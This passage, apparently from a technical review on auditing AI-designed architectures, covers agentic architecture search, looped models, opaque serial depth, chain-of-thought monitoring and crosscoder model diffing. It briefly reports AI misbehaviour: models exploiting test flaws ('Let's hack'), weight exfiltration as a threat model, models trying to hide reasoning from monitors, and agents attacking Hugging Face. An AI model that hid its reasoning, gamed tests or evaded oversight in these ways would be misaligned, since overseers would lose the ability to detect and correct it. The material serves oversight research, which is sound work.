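Later systems gave agents narrower jobs. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from Meta. In AIRA-Compose, eleven agents spend 24 hours combining basic building blocks into small models, and the researchers enlarge the best ones to as many as 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures, some pure transformers and some hybrids of transformer and Mamba components. At a billion parameters, the best transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and the best hybrid by 3.8%. In AIRA-Design, twenty agents write new attention mechanisms from scratch. On two tasks with long texts, these came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs.

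The two results involve different tests and baselines, so they don't show that recombining parts works better than inventing them. But recombined designs are easier to examine, because an examiner can apply existing tools to familiar blocks and may need new ones for a new attention mechanism.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, brought back the fixed search space and had a language model write it. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

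1. The model proposes complete architectures, up to 160 in all, and sees how each one performs after a short training run. The best becomes the seed.
2. The model divides the seed into at most 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
3. A conventional genetic algorithm searches the combinations, training up to 160 of them.

Twenty slots with eight alternatives each would give 8^20 combinations, about a billion billion. AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying images to finding cosmic rays in telescope pictures. The seed architecture alone beat the baselines on 10, so most of the success came before the conventional search. The search still helped on most tasks, most of all on images projected onto a sphere, where the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%. These results come from single runs with one seed.

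Jeong and colleagues' genetic algorithm starts from a population that includes the seed, so they could have reported the seed again whenever the search failed to improve on it. They excluded the seed from the results, which gave two tasks slightly worse scores but usefully lets readers see where the third phase added nothing.

Unlike with ASI-Arch, an auditor can also use the slots to describe the winning architecture as a seed plus one choice per slot, and can draw random combinations of choices to measure how much the search contributed.

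### A team of research agents

Liu, An and colleagues returned to open-ended design in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026). They gave sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian statistics or control of dynamical systems, and a budget of 80 proposals. Their baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a later human design, and their comparison includes none of ASI-Arch's designs.

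Each proposal has to state what should change, why that should help, and what result would count against it. Two reviewing agents assess it, a separate agent writes the code, and the proposer then records what the outcome supports. The program chooses whose turn it is by

selection score = average reward + 0.25 × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of proposals that an agent has completed and N is the total for all agents, with older proposals counting for less. If N is 40, an agent with one proposal gets a bonus of 0.48 and an agent with four gets 0.24. This gives agents with few proposals a chance while favouring those whose designs have improved on the team's best.

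The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), extends GDN2 with a single addition. Beside each 128-by-128 memory grid, it keeps a list of 128 numbers that contributes equally to every lookup. The new recurrence fits in four short equations, which makes it much easier to describe than ASI-Arch's winners. The comparison is also fairer, because Liu, An and colleagues trained architectures that needed more computation on less text, keeping total computation equal. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN had a higher average score than GDN2 in every category, including 54.5% against 52.7% on common-sense questions. BoolQ accounts for over two-fifths of the common-sense lead. Each model was again trained with only one seed.

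The search used a proxy that overstated the small CFDN model's ability to retrieve facts from long texts. The full test hides a fact in a text and asks the model for it. To save time, the search version revealed the first token of the answer, supplied the correct token after each later step, and scored only the later predictions. On the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the small CFDN model scored 98.4% on this version. When it had to produce the whole answer, it scored 1.0%, while GDN2 scored 19.2%. The scores reported for three models imply that the proxy supplied about three-quarters of CFDN's winning margin in the search. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN no longer failed the full version of that task, scoring 99.6%, but its average lead over GDN2 across the hidden-fact tasks was only 0.4 points, with large gains on some and large losses on others.

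Liu, An and colleagues also ran the search without the scientific backgrounds, without private memories, and with agents taking equal turns. The full team found the best design, but they ran each arrangement only once, and a single lucky find can decide which comes first. New designs beat their parents in 9 of 41 cases for the full team and 15 of 46 with equal turns.

### Code, lineage and failures

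These searches leave different records:

| Search | Code | Lineage | Stated reasons | Failed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | System and 105 designs released | One parent per design | Written after the code | Trained designs logged |
| AgentNAS | System released | Seed plus one choice per slot | Summary after each round | Included in the summaries |
| Research team | Equations and settings published, no code release announced | One declared main parent | Written before the experiment | Rejections and failures recorded |

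A copy of the ASI-Arch repository, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, lists the database among the released material. If the database holds all 1,773 results, an outsider can estimate how much of the winners' lead is due to luck. It may still omit attempts that never produced a result. In a later test with a budget of 120 attempts, only 37% produced a valid result.

Lineage helps an auditor find the step where a feature or fault first appeared. In ASI-Arch, about 78% of the successes found after the first 900 designs had a parent among those 900, so one early mistake could have spread widely. But besides the parent, the researcher agent received four other designs and three notes from the literature, any of which could have supplied the decisive idea.

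The research team's lineage consists of links that the agents declared. Four agents appear in CFDN's history. The first added the list of numbers, the second changed what it represents, and the third rescaled the corrections. A later version updated the grid before the list, which improved text prediction but worsened the other two scores, and the fourth agent reversed the order. Liu, An and colleagues warn that these links don't prove that one agent learned from another. An auditor could check the links by comparing the code of parent and child.

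### Whether a stated reason explains a design

ASI-Arch's instructions require the researcher agent to write the code first and "only then" explain it. The explanation may describe what guided the design, or it may be a plausible story made up to fit the finished code, and a reader can't tell which from the record.

The analyzer's instructions require it to explain the "precise mechanisms" behind both improvements and declines, but many of these changes will be noise. With 500 questions per test, a score near 35% has a standard deviation of about two points from chance alone. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the small DeltaNet scored 50.4% and Gated DeltaNet 45.6%. An analyzer required to explain such a gap will produce a mechanism whether or not one exists, and the program feeds its report into the next design.

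An agent's reason for a design is more informative if it comes before the experiment, because the result can contradict it. *Building AI Research Teams* asks for a reason in advance, and the prompts in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) also require a testable hypothesis for each image network and a condition that would disprove it. How much this helps depends on the condition. If an agent predicts only that the average score will rise, a higher score supports every explanation equally well.

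According to Liu, An and colleagues, updating the list first in CFDN gives shared information priority, and the grid then learns whatever error remains. The equations confirm this order, but under the settings used, the list can remove at most about 16% of the error at a token. At the start of training, when the gate is half open, it removes 0.4%. Small corrections can add up over a long text because the list doesn't fade, but the equations alone don't show that the new order caused the better scores.

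To test that, someone would have to train both versions from several seeds, changing only the order, and check whether the list holds the shared information. This is feasible for small models. ASI-Arch's first stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 designs, or about 5.6 GPU-hours each. At that rate, training two versions of one design from ten seeds each would take about 110 GPU-hours.

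## Network depth and reasoning that is not written down

A language model that runs the same layers several times can compute for longer before it writes a word. An auditor who reads the model's written reasoning may then see less of how it reached an answer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and describe it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They designed it by hand, but an architecture search could choose the number of loops just as it chooses widths and connections.

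### How Huginn works

Huginn has eight layers. The first two turn the text into lists of numbers, the next four form a block that the model runs repeatedly, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The block starts from a random state for each token, and each loop produces a new one:

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

Here e is the output of the first two layers, s_(i−1) is the state after the previous loop, and R is the block. The model feeds in e at every loop, which keeps the process stable. With r loops, a signal passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. Every loop uses the same weights, so extra loops add computation but no parameters.

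Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens. They drew the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so the model would work at many settings. An earlier attempt failed because the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and it predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. In the successful run, accuracy rose with the number of loops:

| Loops | Layers in sequence | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (knowledge) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
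|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 24.9% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 31.4% | 59.4% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 25% | 50% |

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model scored 0% with one loop and 42.1% with 32, under the more lenient of two marking rules. It also wrote out its working on this version of the test, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. Its HellaSwag score rose from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, although Geiping and colleagues write that eight loops nearly reach the peak. The rows may follow different scoring rules, so small differences between them should be treated with caution.

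A model with the same architecture, trained with a single pass through the block, scored 2.2% on GSM8K after 180 billion tokens, while the looped model scored 10.2% at the same point. The looped model had used the same data but about 16 times as many layer passes per token. The comparison shows that the extra computation helped, but not whether ordinary layers would have used it better.

### Steps in sequence

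A transformer with 60 layers performs 60 steps in sequence to produce a token, however hard the question is, because each layer needs the output of the previous one. Attention lets the model use what it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer takes input only from the previous layer, so a path through attention also has at most 60 steps.

The model can reason further by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and the next pass starts again from the first layer. Developers call the text a model writes before its answer the chain of thought.

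| Design | Steps in sequence | Longest stretch without text |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, 1 token | 60 | 60 |
| 60 layers run eight times, 1 token | 480 | 480 |
| 60 layers, 100 tokens | 6,000 | 60 |
| 60 layers run eight times, 100 tokens | 48,000 | 480 |

The third design does far more sequential work than the second, but a reader gets a token after every 60 steps.

### The argument for monitoring written reasoning

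Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, built a case for oversight on this limit. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps before it has to write a token.
2. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, probably need planning that takes more steps than that.
3. The model must therefore keep intermediate results in its chain of thought.
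4. People can understand this text, because the model learned to write from human language.
5. A monitor, usually another program, can read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour.

Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues treat this tendency as a weaker basis for monitoring, since further training could remove it. In their examples, models exploiting a flaw in a test wrote "Let's hack", and it's unclear whether the models needed to write it.

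Investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) that reading them was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, expressed the first premise as a number called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between points that people can read. They count elementary operations instead of layers, because it's unclear what one layer is in an unfamiliar architecture. Each operation has at most two inputs, and operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add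 two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up.

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a cut-off at zero, which is 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four products and applies the cut-off, which is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four products, which is 3 steps.

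The depth is at most 9. Another arrangement of operations might compute the same outputs in fewer steps, and nobody can check every arrangement, so published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 steps at one billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, on the longest texts each model accepts. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds 20 steps for the largest model.

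Other architectures increase the depth much more. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word, so the total depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a model can read and write activations in a memory that lasts between conversations, its size does not limit its depth.

A model's measured depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. Assuming 48 steps, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, its depth is about 48 times as large.

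Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule for deciding this before training. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if its outputs still come from that vocabulary, and if nobody has since changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. For a standard transformer they estimate

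depth ≈ L × (4·log2 d + log2 S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm rounds up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers eight times gives 41,280. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

By the same formula, Huginn has a depth of about 650 with one loop, 10,700 with 32 and 21,100 with 64. At its usual setting it is no deeper than some large ordinary models, but whoever runs it can double its depth by changing the number of loops. The weights are the same at every setting, so an auditor needs to know how many loops the developer allows in use.

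The auditor also needs to know whether anything besides text carries over from one token to the next. Huginn normally starts each token from a fresh random state. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops per token on average. With that change, the state carries over through the whole answer without being converted to text. At 32 loops per token, 100 tokens would form an unread path of about 12,800 layers, compared with 132 when each token starts from a fresh state.

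### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of an ordinary transformer, but developers can change the architecture. In September 2026 Kahn reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra. He gives efficiency as the motive. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). Outsiders can't check this because neither model's architecture is public.

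A looped model still writes a chain of thought if its developer trains it to. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the text and that a larger ordinary model might also need to write less. This is a fair objection to treating loops as a special danger, but loops differ from ordinary layers because someone can increase the number of loops later, possibly with little or no retraining. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

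It's harder to say how much depth is too much. The theory behind the first premise describes how limits grow with input length, but it doesn't give a number of steps for planning a cyberattack. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has asked specialists in circuit complexity, who so far think a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also cites experiments in which a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, with length measured by the time a person would take. If that held generally, doubling the layers would lengthen such tasks about sixfold, and "within a factor of two" would be less reassuring than it sounds. The estimate is uncertain, though, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

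Korbak and colleagues defend the second premise least firmly. They call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. A model that people already trust with important tasks could do damage with a single simple action.

The third premise guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's written reasoning did not fully explain how it reached its answer, and warn that harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety on tasks a model could do internally. Researchers can measure some of what is missing. In one kind of test, they alter some prompts, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought which prompts they altered. OpenAI has built a suite of 13 monitoring evaluations, of three kinds, in 24 environments.

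The evidence is more favourable on hard tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought* describes two studies from 2025 in which models needed written reasoning to do well. The models struggled to succeed at the task while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. This supports the third and fourth premises together, but only for models of that generation.

Training can also weaken the fourth premise without any change in architecture. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps the chain of thought in plain English. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's own documentation shows that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. They consider greater depth a plausible but unproven cause.

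### Reading a looped state

If researchers could translate a looped state into words, depth would matter less. Geiping and colleagues made a first attempt to see how Huginn's states change from loop to loop. They ran the model for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. They also projected the states' paths onto a few directions in which the states varied most.

The states of many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others orbited, including the state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and a few drifted steadily in one direction. States took longer to settle for the important words of a question than for the rest, and restarting from different random states gave similar paths.

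An auditor can use these patterns to measure, for example, which words took the most loops, but not to tell what result the model had reached at any loop. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model might use the drifting states to count loops and the orbits to help with arithmetic. They looked at only a few examples and did not alter the states to test either idea.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens as a possible way to read latent thoughts, but don't assume that it works. It converts an intermediate state into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate opaque reasoning into text, and testing which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing anything. Sheffield and colleagues would not count such a translation as readable if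 training had strongly optimised it to carry information about the states. A sentence could then look ordinary but encode something else. No study appears to have translated a looped model's reasoning reliably enough for the translation to replace its chain of thought in an audit.

### What a search would select

An architecture search that scores designs only on accuracy and speed does not reward readable reasoning. Suppose it compares two equally accurate designs. The first has 60 layers and writes 400 tokens of reasoning, which takes 24,000 layer passes. The second runs its 60 layers eight times per token but writes only 40 tokens, which takes 19,200. If time is proportional to layer passes, the search picks the second. The longest stretch of computation without text then grows from 60 layer passes to 480, and the auditor has a tenth as much reasoning to read.

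If the second design needed 60 tokens, it would take 28,800 passes and lose. Eight loops pay off only if they cut the text by more than a factor of eight, so speed can count for or against written reasoning. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists a cost on one side: a written chain of thought takes up more of the model's context as it grows, while looping takes up none. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes costs on the other. Each loop delays the next token, and standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so memory use grows too. The largest looped models in the research literature reportedly use only two to four loops, according to a summary that a language model wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

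NVIDIA's searches for faster models, if anything, produced shallower ones. Removing and merging parts of layers left fewer steps per token, and one of the resulting models wrote longer answers than its parent. The searches could not add loops because their search spaces contained none.

The agents that designed linear-attention layers were working with a type of architecture in which depth can increase. These layers update a memory at every token, so a computational path can run along the text as well as up through the layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that Kimi-K3, which uses Gated DeltaNet layers, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and they consider this somewhat concerning. ASI-Arch's fitness function rewarded improvements over DeltaNet and had no term for depth. There appear to be no published figures for the depth of its designs, so it's unknown whether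 the search increased it.

No published search appears to include a term for readable reasoning, and nobody seems to have shown a search selecting against it. A depth-based term would be easy to calculate, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that estimates depth in a few seconds from an architecture alone, without training. Its estimates for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than careful hand calculations, which matters little for ranking candidates if the error is similar for all of them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the reasoning it covers. These ratings are closer to what an auditor wants, but each candidate would first have to be trained well enough to reason in text.

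The proposals so far concern decisions that people make. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability before adopting a new architecture, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends monitorability as a key metric in development. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further and asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to publish how they trade performance against monitorability. Outside evaluators could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

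Depth would have its own faults as a search objective. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. The measure also counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has garbled it. A search with a depth limit could therefore reject a harmless architecture and keep one whose written reasoning nobody can follow.

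## Comparing the internals of models built differently

An auditor who can't follow a new model's written reasoning may still learn something by comparing its internals with those of a model that researchers already know well. This is called model diffing, after programmers' practice of reviewing only the lines that changed between two versions of a program. It can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Most earlier work compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, so the layers matched one to one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different structures. The researchers found some real differences in behaviour, though they report that most of what the method flagged was not a meaningful difference.

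### Sparse autoencoders

A model with 4,096 channels has to keep track of far more than 4,096 concepts. Each channel therefore helps to represent many of them, and an examiner learns little by reading channels one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

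x̂ = Σ f_i d_i

The first line is the encoder. It measures how strongly x points in the direction w_i and gives feature i a value of zero if the result is negative. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the features' own directions d_i in proportion to their values. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given token, and λ sets its strength. Many of the features respond to a recognisable subject, such as hiking trails or legal language. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do this.

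### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends this to two models, A and B. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes a single set of feature values, and has to reconstruct both activations from it:

f_i = S(½(u_i · x_A + v_i · x_B))

x̂_A = Σ f_i a_i

x̂_B = Σ f_i b_i

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary loss

Each feature has one direction in model A, a_i, and another in model B, b_i, so the models can have different widths. S replaces the penalty and keeps only the largest values, on average 200 of the 131,072 features per token. The auxiliary loss reactivates features that have stopped responding.

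The two models may also split text into tokens differently. If one has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the program adds tokens to the shorter piece until the two pieces match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts with the first pair of models.

### How a unique feature gets lost

Suppose each model has only two channels. Both models represent song lyrics, but only model A represents refusing a request on copyright grounds. The ideal dictionary would be:

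| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Copyright refusal | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the lyrics feature has the value 2 and the refusal feature has the value 1 on a request for lyrics. The activations are then (2, 1) in A and (1.2, 1.6) in B, and the dictionary reconstructs both exactly.

If there is room for only one feature, training can merge the two into a feature with the directions (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.6). The merged feature also reconstructs the request exactly. When a text contains lyrics but no refusal, it still accounts for 89% of the squared activations, so separating the two would reduce the loss only slightly.

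To find features that belong to one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

share of A = ‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

The share is 1 for the refusal feature in the table, 0.5 for the lyrics feature, and 0.53 for the merged feature. The merged feature therefore looks shared, and the refusal goes unnoticed.

Training a standard crosscoder generally favours shared features, because a shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models and a unique one does so for only one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on a Llama model and a Qwen model, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had directions in Qwen about an eighth as long as their directions in Llama.

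### Reserving features for each model

To fix this, they divide the dictionary before training. In the main experiments, they reserved 5% of the features, about 6,550, for each model and shared the remaining 90%. A feature reserved for A takes only A's activations as input and helps reconstruct only those. In the example, once a shared feature covers the lyrics, what remains in A is (0, 1), and a reserved feature can learn it without being influenced by B's activations.

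Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the divided dictionary on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which about 51 were unique to each model. It recovered more of the unique concepts than the standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in places reserved for unique ones or features that matched no concept. The researchers show the false positive rates only in a chart. They argue that in a safety audit missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm, which later checks can remove.

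But a feature reserved for one model is exclusive to it by construction, so the label alone is not evidence that the models differ. Training would probably fill many of the reserved places even if an auditor compared two copies of the same model. Evidence of a difference has to come from the later checks.

### Steering the features

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained on 100 million matched tokens of web text and chat, using a layer near the middle of each model. A language model then labelled the features and flagged those that might relate to harm, bias, censorship and similar concerns.

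To test what a feature does, they steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token. A strength of 1 scales the direction by the highest value the feature reached in the training data, and a negative strength subtracts the direction.

One of Qwen's reserved features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. When steered with this feature at a strength of −1.5, it described the protests and the army's suppression of them, and at +2 it defended the government's policies. Across 30 prompts on sensitive subjects, steering changed Qwen's answers in the expected direction and hardly affected Llama's. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending, while Llama had one for American exceptionalism.

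The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, but it is built on a Qwen3-8B model, so this is weaker confirmation than finding one in an unrelated Chinese model would be.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With positive steering, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. With negative steering, it stopped refusing requests for protected texts, but mostly invented the text instead of reciting it. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features in Qwen, but they hadn't known about the copyright mechanism, so this feature is their best evidence that the method can reveal something an auditor wasn't looking for.

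Llama described the United States when asked to describe India in a test of whether its feature was specific to the United States. But the steering strength was 10, meaning ten times the feature's highest natural value. A result at that strength shows what a direction can force a model to write, which may not be what the feature does in ordinary use. The changes in Qwen are better evidence because they came at strengths between 0.5 and 2.

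### How many of the differences are real

Few of the reserved features led to a finding:

| Model | Reserved features | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6,553 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Most of the 1,063 flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking or sexual content. Often both models had a similar feature. For example, Qwen had a reserved feature for hacking techniques and Llama had one for exploiting software, although the two models refuse such requests in much the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that many of these features are false positives, or that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

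They also scored exclusivity by a method that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and they subtracted the rating from 6, so a higher score meant less similar effects. All the main findings got the top score of 5, but so did features for hiking trails, winter weather and leap years.

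In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples, steering Llama with a certain feature made it write about floating islands, while steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases about "the user". The judge rated the effects completely different, which gives the top exclusivity score. But Qwen can no doubt write about islands too, so the translation probably failed. The researchers accept that an exclusive feature means only that the other model has no matching direction, and that the other model may still represent the concept.

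The findings also depend on the seed. The researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times with 5% reserved for each model. Of the ten political features that appeared in at least one run, only the Communist Party feature appeared in all three, while four appeared in two runs and five in one. Nine of the ten appeared in the run behind the main results, but only three and four appeared in the other two. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could therefore miss most of what another seed would reveal. Any crosscoder can also miss what its features don't capture, which in this case was about 18% of the variation in the activations.

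### State-space models

All four of these models are transformers, and Llama and Qwen have the same width. An architecture search may produce a less familiar design, as when ASI-Arch's agents rewrote the attention layer.

State-space models are the best-studied alternative. Like linear attention, a state-space layer carries a memory of fixed size along the text. For a single number h in that memory,

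h_t = k_t × h_(t−1) + w_t × x_t

where x_t is the input at token t, k_t is the share of the old memory that the layer keeps, and w_t is how much of the input it writes. If k is always 0.9, a value written ten tokens ago has shrunk to 35% of its original size. In Mamba, a widely studied state-space model, both k and w depend on the input, so the layer can hold on to one token and quickly forget another. Before each update, a short convolution blends the current token with the three before it.

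A transformer can look up any earlier token, while Mamba has to compress the whole text into its memory. If the two end up with similar features, an auditor could apply knowledge gained from one to the other.

### An overlap of 99.98%

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model align strongly with features in Pythia, a small transformer. Their measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

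They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each feature was active. For each of the 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap:

overlap = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

The best match in the experiment had an overlap of only 0.41, which means that the two features coincide on about 58% of their tokens if they are active equally often. The threshold for "aligned" was 0.35, or about 52%. The researchers chose it after seeing that the overlaps ran from 0.23 to 0.41, so "aligned" means that a feature's overlap was toward the top of that range and does not show that the match is close.

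Chance could also produce these values if some features are active very often. If one Pythia feature responds to every token, any Mamba feature that responds to 38% of tokens has an overlap of 0.38 with it, whatever its subject. Nearly all the best matches lie between 0.35 and 0.41, and such a narrow band is consistent with this explanation. Each Mamba feature was also matched to the best of 32,768 Pythia features, which inflates the scores. Comparing the matches with random pairs would help settle the question, but Nagaraj and colleagues leave this to future work.

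They also report that Mamba mixes unrelated patterns. One feature responded to slashes in web addresses, to the hyphen in "K-12" and to capital letters in a Spanish film title, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine such patterns. They call these features neurons, but they come from sparse autoencoders, and Mamba's autoencoder had little more than a third as many features as Pythia's. An autoencoder with fewer features may merge patterns that a larger one would separate. The claim also rests on a single pair of features, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

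### A comparison with baselines

An earlier study is more convincing because it measured how much features vary when the architecture stays the same. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with a slightly larger Pythia model. The two models had the same width, tokenizer and training text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both.

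Each Pythia feature was matched with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated most highly with its own over a million tokens. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together.

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

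Most of the shortfall from 1 appears even when the model is the same and only the autoencoders differ. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many candidates for each match. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, and the results supported the same conclusion.

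The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. An auditor looking for censorship or deception cares about complex features, so the average overstates how well the relevant features match across models. The same pattern appeared between two Pythia models, which suggests that differences in architecture are not the main cause.

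The researchers also compared how the two designs complete a repeated pair. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", a model can predict "Curie" by looking up what followed "Marie" the first time. A transformer typically does this with two attention heads. The first marks each token with the token before it, so "Curie" is marked with "Marie". At the second "Marie", the other head looks for the token with that mark and copies it.

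Wang and colleagues found Mamba's version by replacing internal values with values from altered texts and measuring the effect on the prediction. The most important memory was in layer 17. The convolution there combines the two names and writes them to the memory one token after "Curie". Mamba's method is much the same as the transformer's, but an auditor who looked for the information at "Curie" would miss it.

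These results suggest that small transformers and small state-space models trained on the same text learn many of the same simple features, and that at least one mechanism has a close counterpart. They don't show that a rare or complex behaviour found in one model will have a counterpart in the other.

### What an auditor has to rebuild

Even if two architectures learn similar features, an auditor can't simply apply the old tools to the new model:

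| Tool | In a new architecture |
|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Work unchanged |
| Steering | Works, but needs directions for the new model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needs training again for each model |
| Crosscoder | Needs training again for each pair of models |
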